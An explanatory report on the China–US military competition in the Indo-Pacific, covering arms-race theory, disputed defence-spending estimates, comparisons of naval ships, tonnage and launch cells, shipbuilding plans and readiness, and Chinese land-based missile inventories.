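# The Indo-Pacific arms race: ships, missiles and artificial intelligence

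## What an arms race is and how a military balance is measured

An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up their armed forces in response to one another. The largest competitors in the Indo-Pacific are China and the United States. Both are building warships, missiles and drones, and now also compete in military artificial intelligence (AI). China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), include a navy and a Rocket Force, which operates the country's land-based missiles. The US defence department, or Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its Indo-Pacific Command, which Admiral Samuel Paparo led in April 2026, directs US forces from India's western border to the US west coast. The US allies Japan, South Korea, Australia and the Philippines are also arming, as is Taiwan.

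### Taiwan and the first island chain

Taiwan is a self-governing island off the Chinese coast that Beijing claims as its territory. It sits near the middle of the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan and the Philippines towards the Malay Peninsula. Chinese warships have to pass through gaps in this chain to reach the open Pacific, and the United States and its allies have bases along it. Control of Taiwan would therefore also affect China's access to the Pacific and the military position of the United States and its allies along the chain.

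Most military planning on both sides starts from a possible war there. Lieutenant General James Adams directs the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. In a statement for the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Posture Hearing* of the US House of Representatives, he said the PLA was developing the means to seize Taiwan by force, project power across the chain and disrupt an American intervention. A PLA exercise in April 2025 showed progress towards a blockade of the island, including targeting its energy infrastructure.

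Paparo made a similar assessment in a report to Congress dated 6 April 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, which summarised Bloomberg's account of the report, he wrote that the PLA trains for two main missions, forcing unification and countering US and allied forces, and aims to be ready by 2027. Being ready to attack does not mean China has decided to do so, and a US intelligence assessment earlier in 2026 had softened the Pentagon's older projections of an attempt by 2027.

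### How an arms race differs from ordinary arming

The economist Ron Smith, in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (2020), describes arms races as enduring rivalries in which pairs of hostile powers compete to acquire military capability. Two neighbours can therefore buy submarines in the same year without being in an arms race. Bernard Loo, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, set stricter tests in *Arms Races in Asia?* (2010). The states must acknowledge each other as likely enemies and shape their forces to fight each other. If one buys attack submarines, for example, the other must respond with better submarines or the means to hunt them.

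Many build-ups fail these tests. In the 1980s Southeast Asian air forces bought their first supersonic fighters, and observers feared a race. But the aircraft were mostly early-1970s designs, and the buyers did not add the refuelling aircraft needed for long-range attacks. Loo thought that the replacement of obsolete equipment, or national pride, explained the purchases just as well. In the 1990s Western forces shrank, arms manufacturers went looking for customers, and Asian governments with growing economies bought modern weapons at low prices.

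Loo judged in 2010 that talk of an Asian arms race was premature, partly because neither Japan nor India had a relationship of acknowledged hostility with China. That judgement is now out of date, at least for Japan. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), links the build-up that Japan began in 2022 to its concerns about China and North Korea. The United States and China meet the tests even more clearly. Paparo reports that the PLA trains against US forces, and he asks for weapons to use against larger enemy fleets. An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, also finds an action-reaction dynamic in the two countries' operational concepts, or ideas of how they would fight.

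The term "arms race" is contested. A commentary on nuclear forces in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, points out that scholars share no definition of it, and that the best-informed studies of the Cold War found no close link between American and Soviet moves. A model of two competing states may also be too simple for Asia. Gilang Kembara (2026), in RSIS's *The New Naval Arms Race*, describes the current growth of navies as a contest among many states, in which a fleet that one government builds against a particular rival also worries others.

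### The security dilemma

States can enter an arms race even when none of them wants to attack. One state buys weapons to protect itself, and its neighbour, unsure of their purpose, buys weapons in response. Both end up poorer and less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Sea mines can serve both defence and attack. In his report, Paparo asks for $531 million for Quickstrike, a family of mines that aircraft drop into shallow water. An American planner can see them as a way to stop an invasion fleet bound for Taiwan, while a Chinese planner can see that they could also close China's ports. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and attackers have the advantage. He thought states could protect themselves without alarming others when defensive weapons are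 recognisable and defenders have the advantage.

Liff and Ikenberry (2014), in *Racing toward Tragedy?*, applied this reasoning to the Asia-Pacific. China was investing heavily in its forces, largely to offset American military superiority. The United States responded by strengthening its alliances and its presence in the region, which China saw as containment. Liff and Ikenberry found some evidence of a security dilemma, though not yet of a full-scale arms race. They also found states arming because of real conflicts of interest, in which at least one side believed the other wanted to change the status quo.

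The two causes call for different remedies. Restraint and credible reassurance can slow the build-up if both sides only want security, but reassurance achieves much less if their aims conflict. The dispute over Taiwan involves both causes, because Beijing's stated aim of unification would change the status quo, and each side's preparations for war look threatening to the other.

### Richardson's model

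Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist and Quaker, began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. His arms race model has two:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the level of arms of the first country and y that of the second. The left-hand sides, dx/dt and dy/dt, are the rates at which those levels change over time. The other letters stand for the pressures on each government:

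- k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The larger k is, the more the first country adds for every unit that the second one holds.
- a and b measure what Richardson called fatigue, the cost and strain of keeping up one's own arms. These terms carry a minus sign because they slow the build-up.
- g and h stand for grievances, which push a country to arm whatever the other side holds. They are negative when a country is content.

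An example with invented numbers shows how much the outcome depends on the reaction terms, k and l. If a = b = 1, g = h = 10 and k = l, the two countries are alike, so they settle at the same level. At that level neither changes, so the first equation becomes 0 = kx − x + 10, which gives x = 10/(1 − k). If neither side reacts to the other (k = l = 0), each settles at 10, purely because of its grievances. With k = l = 0.5 each settles at 20, and with k = l = 0.9 at 100. At k = l = 1 they never settle, and both add arms at a steady pace. Above 1 they add arms ever faster.

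The level therefore rises slowly at first and then steeply as the reaction terms approach the fatigue terms. Two countries that are not alike can settle at a stable level only if a times b is greater than k times l, according to Florida State University's lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*. The notes also describe a case close to the security dilemma, in which both sides are content (g and h are negative) but react strongly to each other. An arms race can still follow if they start with enough weapons. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intent comes from defensiveness, which in the model means large values of k and l.

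If each country reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, rather than to the size of the other's arsenal, the arsenals in the model always settle at stable levels. Richardson thought this kind of rivalry had some effect, but concluded that it could not be the whole explanation, since arms races do happen.

Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913, and their yearly growth fitted the equations closely, with the reaction terms well above the fatigue terms. But the fit rested on only four data points, and as Smith notes, spending can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an influential arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. Later statistical studies have found little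 evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both acquired nuclear weapons. The results also depend on how a researcher measures arms, and even on the exchange rate. The model is best used to sort out possible causes, and it cannot forecast how many ships either navy will build.

### Software, and what military AI covers

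The term ky also implies that the first country knows what y is. This is roughly true for ships. A destroyer spends years in a shipyard, where satellites can photograph it, and later sails in public view. Software is much harder to observe. A drone can look exactly the same after it receives a new target-recognition program. A government that cannot see its rival's progress has to guess, and if it assumes the worst, it may arm against a capability that does not exist.

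Military AI is software that does work that used to require a person's perception or judgement in the armed forces. Some of it gives weapons and vehicles autonomy, the ability to carry out a task such as navigating or recognising a target without a person directing it. Autonomy comes in degrees. A drone may fly a route by itself but still wait for a human to approve an attack. Autonomy can also reduce the number of people needed. Two people can run one of Singapore's uncrewed patrol boats, according to Kembara, while the navy's Independence-class patrol ships need a crew of 23.

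Armed forces also use AI to analyse sensor data. By Adams's count, China has more than 500 satellites with optical, radar and other sensors, and they improve its chances of finding American aircraft carriers. These sensors produce more images and signals than human analysts can examine, so software searches the data for ships, aircraft or unusual movements. AI can also help commanders and their staffs by combining reports into one picture of the battlefield, comparing possible plans or suggesting which unit should attack which target. An error in this kind of support can spread further than a fault in a single drone, because many units may act on the same wrong information.

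Much of this technology comes from outside the armed forces. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that AI differs from earlier strategic technologies because it has both civilian and military uses, serves many purposes and depends on private companies. An outside observer who counts a country's AI chips or data centres is therefore counting mostly civilian capacity, and has to estimate how much of it the armed forces could use.

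### Inputs, stocks, flows and outcomes

Nobody can observe military strength directly before a war, so analysts use indicators to estimate it. Military spending is an input, which shows how much effort a government is making but is a poor measure of the result. Ships in service and missiles in storage are stocks, the forces available on a given day. Yearly production is a flow, which shows how fast a stock can grow or how quickly a country could replace its losses. War games, in which players or computers simulate a conflict, produce estimated outcomes that depend on the designers' assumptions about inputs, stocks and flows.

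These indicators can give different results. The United States allocated $13.9 billion to its Virginia-class attack submarines in 2025, according to SIPRI. That money counted as an input immediately, but it adds to the stock only when the shipyards deliver the boats years later. A country with a large stock and slow production may be strong in the first weeks of a war but weak after several months.

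Counts also leave out quality. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, in which Israel defeated larger Arab forces within six days through better training, doctrine and readiness. According to the commentary, comparisons of two fleets also omit combat experience and allies. There is no agreed unit for measuring these advantages, which is one reason published comparisons rely so heavily on numbers of ships and missiles and on spending.

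### Military spending as a disputed figure

Analysts disagree about what to include in military spending and how to convert it into a common currency, so it is harder to compare than it looks. By Adams's figures, China announced a military budget of $253 billion for 2025 and $275 billion for 2026. The announced increase for 2026 was 7 per cent, but the dollar figure rose by almost 9 per cent, most likely because the yuan had gained value against the dollar.

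The DIA estimates that China spent between $325 billion and $400 billion on its military in 2025, 28 to 58 per cent more than the $253 billion China announced for that year. The estimate includes items that the official budget omits, such as subsidies to defence companies and military investment by the provinces. SIPRI's separate estimate for 2025 is $336 billion, near the bottom of the DIA's range.

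SIPRI puts US spending in 2025 at $954 billion, or 2.8 times China's, down from 3.2 times in 2024. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent after inflation, while China's rose by 7.4 per cent. The American fall is a poor guide to the military balance in the Pacific, because it came mainly from a sharp drop in military aid, above all to Ukraine, and SIPRI counts such aid as spending by the donor. Japan spent $62.2 billion, 9.7 per cent more than in 2024. Taiwan's spending rose by 14 per cent, its largest increase since at least 1988, to $18.2 billion, about one-eighteenth of SIPRI's figure for China.

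The American decline will probably be brief. Congress has approved more than $1 trillion for 2026, according to SIPRI figures in Business Today's *Global military spending hits record $2.89 trillion*. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Trump administration requested $1.5 trillion, 44 per cent more than the year before. Congress can change that request. It is more than five times the $275 billion China has announced, but this compares everything the administration hopes to spend with only the part of China's spending that Beijing publishes.

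### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Converting budgets into dollars causes the larger disputes. SIPRI uses market exchange rates, the rates at which banks and traders swap currencies. But a meal, a uniform or a month of a soldier's work costs less in China than in the United States, so a Chinese budget buys more of these things than its dollar value suggests. Purchasing-power comparisons correct for this by using the prices of the same goods in each country.

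The correction depends heavily on which goods are being priced. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024), by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham, uses World Bank price surveys to show this. In 2017 a dollar bought about 6.8 yuan on the market, so 68 billion yuan came to $10 billion. At the purchasing-power rate for the whole economy, 4.2 yuan to the dollar, the same sum came to about $16 billion. At the rate for machinery and equipment, 9.3 yuan to the dollar, it came to only $7.3 billion. Advanced equipment was more expensive in China than the market rate implied, partly because Chinese industry imported many of its machine tools and advanced chips and had to bear the cost of learning to use new technology.

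An analyst who applies the economy-wide rate to an entire defence budget therefore overstates what China can spend on submarines and fighters. The same rate understates the value of China's spending on military pay. A junior sergeant earned about $2,730 a month in the US Army and 7,300 yuan in the PLA, which implies a rate of 2.7 yuan to the dollar. This comparison assumes that the two sergeants are equally well trained.

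Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham used separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment. For both China and the United States, they also included the same kinds of off-budget spending, such as coast guards and veterans' benefits. They estimated 2024 spending at $471 billion for China and about $1.3 trillion for the United States. A later version in War on the Rocks used newer World Bank prices and put China's spending at $474 billion. Both estimates for China are far below the roughly $700 billion that Senator Dan Sullivan put forward in 2023.

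| Comparison | Year | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official defence budgets, market exchange rate | 2024 | $232 billion | $825 billion | 28% |
| SIPRI, market exchange rate | 2025 | $336 billion | $954 billion | 35% |
| *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, purchasing power and off-budget items | 2024 | $471 billion | about $1.3 trillion | 36% |

The totals differ widely, but China's spending as a share of US spending varies less, because a fuller count raises both countries' figures. For 2024 alone, SIPRI puts US spending at 3.2 times China's, which places China at about 31 per cent of the US level, five percentage points below the purchasing-power result. Neither method shows how much US spending pays for forces that could fight in the western Pacific. The United States spreads its navy across the world, as the Lowy Institute commentary observes,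 while China concentrates its navy in the Indo-Pacific.

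## The Chinese and American fleets: hulls, tonnage, launch cells and building rates

China is well ahead by number of ships, a measure that avoids the problem of exchange rates. Its navy has more than 400 battle force ships, according to official US figures in a November 2026 Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times also carried. The US Navy had 286 on 1 November, according to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), cited in PortNews' *US Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan to cost $54bn a year* (2026). The American ships are larger on average and carry more missiles, so the ranking depends on the measure.

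### Which ships count

A battle force ship is one that counts towards the US Navy's official total. The category covers aircraft carriers, submarines, surface warships, mine warfare ships, the amphibious ships that land troops, and the tankers and supply ships that support the rest. The US Navy counts China's fleet in the same way, so the two totals are comparable as ship counts. Erickson (2023), a specialist on the Chinese navy, points out that an instruction from the Secretary of the Navy requires this method.

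The battle force count leaves out small patrol craft. The US Navy has very few of these, but China has about 60 Houbei-class boats armed with anti-ship cruise missiles. They could be significant in fighting inside the first island chain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Naval Modernization* (2025). The count also excludes China's coast guard, which had 141 ships in 2023, and the fishing vessels of its maritime militia. Beijing relies mainly on these two forces to assert its claims in nearby seas.

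Other totals are also in use. In its 2024 report on China's armed forces, the Pentagon counted more than 370 battle force ships. Its 2025 report gave no total, as Geopolitical Monitor notes, so 370 remained the latest published official figure and still appears in articles from 2026. Adding the Houbei boats brings the count to more than 430. The Pentagon's forecast of 435 ships for 2030 is close to that number but excludes the boats.

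*Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, a June 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses a narrower definition. It counts only crewed ships and submarines that displace more than 1,000 metric tons and carry missiles or torpedoes. China had 234 of these and the United States 219. The Chinese figure includes 22 corvettes, or light frigates, that the navy had recently transferred to the coast guard. Without them, China would have 212, fewer than the United States.

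| What the count includes | Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle force ships | 2026 | more than 400 | 286 |
| Battle force ships | 2024 | more than 370 | 296 |
| Battle force ships, plus China's Houbei boats | 2024 | more than 430 | 296 |
| Armed ships above 1,000 tons, no support ships | 2024 | 234 | 219 |
| Chinese combat ships and patrol craft, against all US battle force ships | 2023 | 332 | 291 |

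The Chinese and American figures in the bottom row are not directly comparable, because they exclude China's support ships but include America's. The Congressional Research Service still includes the row, with a warning, because the Pentagon has published the Chinese figures in this form since 2005 and they show the trend.

Much of the growth in China's fleet has been in small ships, with corvettes accounting for 43 per cent of the net increase between 2004 and 2023 in the Pentagon's figures. The United States has more large, versatile ships. CSIS counted 73 American destroyers and 42 Chinese ones, but China had launched 23 of its destroyers in the previous ten years, while the United States had launched 11.

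Having more ships can still be an advantage in itself, because a larger fleet can lose more ships and keep fighting. CSIS cites a study in which the larger fleet won 25 of 28 historical wars. That result does not isolate the effect of numbers, since the state with the larger fleet often also had a larger economy and more shipyards.

### Tonnage

A ship's displacement, the weight of water it pushes aside, is a rough guide to how much fuel, equipment and weaponry it can carry. The US Navy still leads in total tonnage, according to the Wall Street Journal's article, which gives no totals. An American nuclear-powered carrier displaces about 100,000 tons, as much as seven or eight of China's largest surface combatants. China calls these 13,000-ton ships destroyers, while the United States calls them cruisers.

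CSIS attributed about 90 per cent of the American lead in tonnage to carriers and amphibious assault ships, some of the latter being able to operate as small carriers. The military value of the lead therefore depends on how useful carriers would be against China. They would bring aircraft to places where the United States has no airfields, but they would have to operate within range of China's land-based missiles. CSIS estimated that at recent building rates China could pass the United States in the combined tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and frigates in less than ten years.

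China is also building heavier ships than it used to. Its four largest naval yards produced 39 warships with a combined displacement of 550,000 tonnes between 2019 and 2023, according to CSIS figures in the Deccan Herald's *China Submarines*. That averages about 14,000 tonnes per ship. One yard began work in 2023 on the 40,000-ton Sichuan, an amphibious ship that can also launch drones.

### Launch cells

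A launch cell is a vertical tube in a ship's deck that holds and fires one missile, or several small ones. Analysts count a fleet's cells to estimate how many missiles it can carry. In 2024 CSIS put the American total at about 9,900, including 1,168 on submarines, and the Chinese total at about 4,200.

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a think tank in London, reached a similar result. At the end of 2024 it estimated that American surface ships had about 8,400 cells, almost twice as many as China's, according to *China își sporește capacitatea rachetelor flotei, reducând decalajul față de SUA*, an account of a Bloomberg story in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. *The inexorable rise of the Chinese navy*, an opinion column by Marins, gives a wider range for China, from 4,300 to 5,500 cells. The top of that range is about two-thirds of the American surface total.

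CSIS also projected that China would have more launch cells than the United States by 2027 if the trend continued. The United States had 222 times as many cells as China in 2004 and fewer than three times as many in 2024. If the ratio kept falling by the same percentage every year, the two fleets would have the same number of cells around 2028, close to CSIS's projection.

But such a trend is very hard to sustain, and China will almost certainly not take the lead in 2027. The 2004 ratio implies that China then had only a few dozen cells, so one or two new destroyers could double the total. To get from 4,200 cells in 2024 to 9,900 in 2027, China would have to add about 1,900 a year. Its cruisers have 112 cells each, according to EurAsian Times' *China "Shrinks Gap" With U.S. Navy In Vertical Launch System Capability*, so this would take 17 new cruisers a year. China has commissioned ten since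 2020. The American total could also fall as old ships retire, but the US Navy has extended the service lives of 17 destroyers and four cruisers.

The gap is nevertheless narrowing, and new frigates will narrow it further. Asia Times reports that satellite images from June 2026 appear to show 48 cells on China's third Type 054B frigate, up from 32 on the first two. The United States cancelled its own 32-cell frigate, the Constellation class, in November 2025, with only the first two ships under construction. It plans to build the first ships of the replacement class, the FF(X), without built-in cells but with room for up to 16 anti-ship missiles in separate launchers.

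Cell counts leave out older types of missile and torpedo launcher. In 2024 China had 152 warships armed only with these, and the United States had 81. The counts also don't show whether a cell holds an anti-ship missile, an interceptor or nothing. Reloading at sea is technically difficult, so a ship that has fired its missiles generally has to return to port. CSIS estimated that the ability to reload at sea would be equivalent to adding 2,016 cells to the US Navy, an increase of about 20 per cent.

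### Building rates

China added 71 major warships and submarines between 2020 and late 2026, 19 of them in 2025, according to US data described by the Wall Street Journal. The Deccan Herald reported 11 new combat vessels for 2025. Beijing does not disclose fleet numbers, so outsiders' counts depend on which ships they can see and which types they include.

Two neighbouring shipyards on Changxing Island, near Shanghai, show how China sustains this pace. Both build warships for the navy as well as gas carriers and container ships for customers around the world. Satellite images from May 2026 showed two amphibious ships, two cruisers, three destroyers, two frigates and several smaller naval vessels under construction or repair there. Some of these vessels stood on land that had been open fields five years earlier.

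In June 2026 a new class of submarine, probably nuclear-powered, appeared at one of these yards, Jiangnan. Analysts associated nuclear submarines with the Huludao yard in northern China and had not known Jiangnan to build them. Adevărul reports that Huludao also launched a new type of submarine in 2026. A second yard building nuclear submarines could raise China's output considerably, but one boat is not enough to establish a production rate.

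China had already increased its submarine production. *China is building submarines faster than ever, think tank says* (Lendon, 2026) gives IISS estimates that draw on satellite images of shipyards. From 2016 to 2020, China added three nuclear-powered submarines and the United States added seven. From 2021 to 2025, China launched ten, displacing a combined 79,000 tons, and the United States launched seven, displacing 55,500 tons.

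A launched submarine may need a long period of fitting out and trials before it enters service. In early 2025 the United States still had 65 active nuclear-powered submarines to China's 12. If China gained only three boats every five years, it would need almost 90 years to close that gap, though retirements of old American boats and production at Jiangnan could make that time much shorter. China also had 46 conventionally powered submarines, a type the United States does not operate. They have less range and must refuel regularly, but a war over Taiwan would take place close to their bases.

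The United States needs two new Virginia-class attack submarines a year to meet its goal, but its yards have delivered 1.1 to 1.2 a year since 2022. Destroyers and submarines took five or six years to build in the 2000s and take 10 or 11 on current schedules, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

The Pentagon's 2025 report projected that China would have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, compared with a steady American total of 11, The Maritime Executive reported. China has three and is building a fourth, which Western analysts believe will be nuclear-powered. In October 2020 the US Navy had expected China to have only five carriers in 2030 and six in 2040. To reach nine by 2035, China would have to commission six more in about nine years, after commissioning its first three between 2012 and 2025. It would also have to train enough pilots and deck crews to operate them.

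### The claim of 230 times the shipbuilding capacity

Politicians and journalists often say that China has more than 200 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States. CSIS traces the figure of 230 times to an unclassified US Navy briefing slide, which listed capacity of about 23 million tons for China and less than 100,000 tons for the United States.

Those tonnages mostly measure merchant shipbuilding. Chinese yards build more than half of the world's merchant ships each year, while American yards build very few ocean-going ones, so the ratio between the two is enormous. Naval output differs much less. China launched 1.4 times as many nuclear-powered submarines as the United States between 2021 and 2025.

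Large civilian shipyards are useful in a war because they have docks, cranes, steel suppliers and skilled workers that a navy can use to repair damaged ships or build tankers and transports. CSIS concluded that China's yards would give it an advantage in a war lasting more than a few weeks. Their ability to replace lost destroyers quickly is less certain, because warships also need radars, missile launchers and specialised engines, and American forces could attack the yards. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, delivered 40 per cent of the world's new ships in 2023, but US law restricts the construction of American warships abroad.

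### How past forecasts turned out

American forecasts of the size of China's fleet in 2025 fell over time. In November 2022 the Congressional Research Service (2022) cited the Pentagon's forecast of 420 battle force ships. The December edition of the same report gave 400, after the Pentagon had published a new assessment, and by April 2025 the figure was 395.

Two changes probably account for much of the reduction. China transferred 22 corvettes from the battle force to its coast guard, and the Pentagon's count of Chinese submarines fell from 71 in 2021 to 59 in 2022. China was replacing older single-purpose ships with larger multipurpose ones, which raises a fleet's capability faster than its numbers.

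In February 2020 the US Office of Naval Intelligence predicted 400 ships for the end of 2025, an older forecast that was about as accurate as the revised ones. The official count had passed 400 by November 2026. The article does not give the date it passed that number, but 420 was clearly a less accurate forecast for 2025 than 395 or 400.

The same office predicted the size of China's fleet more accurately than its mix of ships. It expected 10 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 2025, but IISS counted six attack and guided-missile submarines early that year. It also expected 120 frigates and corvettes in 2025, and the Pentagon counted 99 at the end of 2023. By then China had 53 carriers, cruisers and destroyers, close to the 55 forecast for 2025.

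China publishes neither a target for the size of its navy nor a shipbuilding schedule, so American analysts infer its plans from shipyards and intelligence. The United States publishes both but has missed its forecasts. An earlier US plan projected 316 battle force ships by fiscal year 2026, according to Inside Defense, but the Navy had 286 in November 2026.

### The American shipbuilding plan

The US Navy released its current 30-year plan on 11 May 2026, after submitting none the year before. The Navy wants 395 vessels in fiscal year 2027 and 450 by the end of fiscal year 2031, according to Military Times' *US Navy open to building ships overseas, new plan says* (2026). Those totals would seem to far exceed the 355 battle force ships that federal law requires.

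However, the 450 vessels include 68 auxiliary ships and 83 uncrewed vessels as well as 299 warships, according to Defense One (2026). The 299 warships are the closest equivalent to the current battle force of 286. On that basis, the US fleet would gain 13 ships in about five years, while China's gained about 30 in roughly the two years after the Pentagon's last published count.

Uncrewed vessels count towards the goal of 450 ships but not towards the legal requirement of 355. *Fy 2027 Shipbuilding Plan Provides Stark Assessment, but Questions Remain* (Reisener, 2026) reports that the Navy expects to have 355 crewed ships by fiscal year 2040. The CBO also counts the planned uncrewed vessels separately from the battle force, which it projects at 398 ships in 2056. Labs (2025) told Congress in *The Navy's 2025 Shipbuilding Plan and Its Implications* that the Navy's previous goal was 381 battle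 force ships, with 134 uncrewed vessels counted separately.

The US Navy wants to order 122 ships and 63 uncrewed vessels over the five years to 2031, according to *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump's 'Golden Fleet'* (Schuler, 2026). The ships include 10 Virginia-class submarines, seven destroyers, four frigates and 23 medium landing ships. The law firm Greenberg Traurig counts only about 75 of the 122 as battle force ships. At current building times, many of the submarines and destroyers will not enter service until the late 2030s.

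The most expensive part is a new class of 15 nuclear-powered battleships named after President Trump. The CBO estimates their cost at $275 billion, or about $18.3 billion each, compared with $22.2 billion for a Ford-class carrier (Roza, 2026, *Trump-class battleship could cost almost as much as an aircraft carrier*). The Navy's estimate of $157 billion excluded nuclear propulsion. Each battleship would carry an unusually large number of weapons, which the CBO says conflicts with the Navy's stated aim of spreading firepower over more vessels.

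Only one American shipyard, Newport News in Virginia, is certified to build nuclear-powered surface ships. It is already behind schedule on three carriers, and the CBO expects the battleships to delay them further. The first Columbia-class ballistic missile submarine is at least a year late and is expected to be delivered in 2028. About 70 per cent of the suppliers of critical submarine parts have no competitor, so a problem at one company can delay a whole submarine.

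The whole programme would cost an average of $53.8 billion a year, 41 per cent more than the average Congress has provided over the past five years. A Senate committee has proposed $41.6 billion for fiscal year 2027, $18.5 billion less than the administration requested. More money would not guarantee more ships. Schuler notes that the Navy acknowledges in the plan that it spends twice as much on shipbuilding as it did two decades ago but has no more ships than in 2003.

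To relieve the main shipyards, the Navy wants 50 per cent of the work done elsewhere, up from 10 per cent. It is also considering having allied yards build tankers and some sections of combat ships. Congress may resist, since members have tried to remove the president's power to waive the ban on foreign-built warships.

### Availability, experience and allies

The totals also count ships that could not fight in the western Pacific at short notice. In early November 2026 the Theodore Roosevelt, the only American carrier in the region, left for the war with Iran while China's newest carrier, the Fujian, was at sea. *China just exposed America's "carrier gap" in the Pacific again* (Feng, 2026) describes this as the third such gap in just over two years. The Roosevelt's arrival would put three of the United States' 11 carriers in the Middle East. China has few comparable commitments. It has as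 many as 100 naval ships at sea on any given day, most of them in Asian waters.

Many American ships are not ready for combat. In April 2026 Admiral James Kilby, the Navy's second most senior officer, told Congress that 66 per cent of cruisers and destroyers met the minimum standards of repair, training, crew and weapons for an emergency deployment. The figure was 62 per cent for attack submarines and 47 per cent for amphibious ships, against a goal of 80 per cent. China publishes no comparable figures, so these percentages cannot show which navy would have more ships available.

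Maintenance delays are a large part of the problem, though they are shrinking. On surface ships they fell from 7,094 days in fiscal year 2019 to 3,266 in 2025, according to *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request for Military Readiness* (Kilby, 2026). The Navy also had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea in February 2026, down from about 23,000 in late 2024. The CBO found that the Navy could crew only 271 of its 286 battle force ships. The shortage affects the civilian-crewed supply ships that a fleet fighting far from home depends on.

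China's navy has weaknesses that a ship count does not measure. The Congressional Research Service lists limited ability to hunt submarines, find targets at long range, resupply warships at sea and operate jointly with the other services. Chinese crews also lack recent combat experience, whereas American crews have fought in the Red Sea and against Iran. China is training harder to make up for this. One of its new cruisers spent 200 days at sea and travelled 50,000 nautical miles, and in June 2025 two Chinese carrier groups exercised against each other in the Pacific beyond Japan. Some of the weaknesses would be less serious near Taiwan, where Chinese ships would be close to their own ports and aircraft.

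The American advantage in quality is clearest in submarines. IISS judges that Chinese designs almost certainly lag behind American and European ones, and the newest Chinese boats are probably noisier, which makes them easier to find. In 2023 researchers at the US Naval War College expected China's next attack submarine to approach the standard of the Improved Akula I, a Russian class from the Cold War. That would be a large step for China and would make its submarines much harder for the United States to track.

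Adding either Japan's or South Korea's fleet to the 219 armed American ships would give a total above China's 234. According to CSIS, Japan had 52 cruisers, destroyers, frigates and helicopter carriers in 2024, and South Korea had 30 surface warships. Marins puts the two countries' combined launch cells at about 1,600. Their ships would also start much closer to Taiwan than most of the US fleet, but the United States cannot count on them, because Japan and South Korea would each decide whether to join the war.

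## Land-based missiles and munitions stocks in the western Pacific

Missiles on the Chinese mainland can reach the waters around Taiwan and most of the bases from which American and Japanese forces would defend the island. The Department of War judged in *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (2,800 to 3,700 km) from China and, in sufficient volume, could seriously disrupt American forces in a regional war. The United States has begun placing its own missile launchers along the first island chain, but its war with Iran has used up many of the interceptors it would need in the Pacific.

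### China's missiles by range

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first minutes of flight, then coasts in a high arc and falls on its target at great speed. A cruise missile flies low under engine power. Analysts sort ballistic missiles by range. In April 2026, Adams gave Congress the DIA's count of the Rocket Force's missiles in 2025 and the change in each class since 2024.

Three of the launcher figures in the table come from the Pentagon's 2025 report, as quoted in the news article *New Pentagon maps show the reach of China's expanding missile force*. The other two come from the 2024 edition, which the missile analyst Decker Eveleth discussed in a blog post, *cmpr 2024 thoughts* (2024).

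| Class | Range | Missiles, 2024 | Missiles, 2025 | Launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic | up to 1,000 km | 900 | 900 | 300 (2024 report) |
| Medium-range ballistic | 1,000 to 3,000 km | 1,300 | 1,300 | 300 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic | 3,000 to 5,500 km | 500 | 550 | 300 |
| Intercontinental ballistic | more than 5,500 km | 400 | 400 | 550 |
| Ground-launched cruise | about 1,500 to 2,000 km | 400 | 300 | 150 (2024 report) |
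| Total | | 3,500 | 3,450 | |

Only the intermediate-range class grew, by 50 missiles. The number of cruise missiles fell by 100, so the total dropped slightly. The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless presented the total as part of an expansion. All the figures are multiples of 50, so they would not show small changes.

The PLA has been retiring old short- and medium-range missiles and fielding new ones, so a class can become more capable without growing. One of the new missiles, the DF-17, carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound. A defender therefore has trouble predicting where it will come down. In 2025 the DIA estimated that China had 600 hypersonic missiles and would have 4,000 by 2035, according to The Washington Times. To reach that total, the PLA would have to add an average of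 340 a year, almost seven times the growth of the intermediate-range class in 2025, though many of the new weapons could replace older ones.

The DIA's count covers only the Rocket Force, not missiles on ships and aircraft. The Department of War estimates that Chinese H-6 bombers can strike land targets 4,000 to 5,500 km from their bases, counting both the distance the bomber can fly and the missile's range. Erickson (2025) reports in *The Pentagon’s New China Report* that the Pentagon also expects the PLA to have trouble coordinating missile strikes by several services, particularly when time is short.

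### Launchers and reloads

China's missile stock limits how long it can keep firing, but it can only fire as many missiles at once as its launchers allow. It has 300 launchers for its 1,300 medium-range missiles. If every launcher worked and survived, the PLA could fire 300 missiles in a first salvo and the rest in four more. If an enemy destroyed half the launchers after the first salvo, the remaining 1,000 missiles would take seven more salvos, so an attack on launchers can slow the rate of fire even if it destroys no stored missiles.

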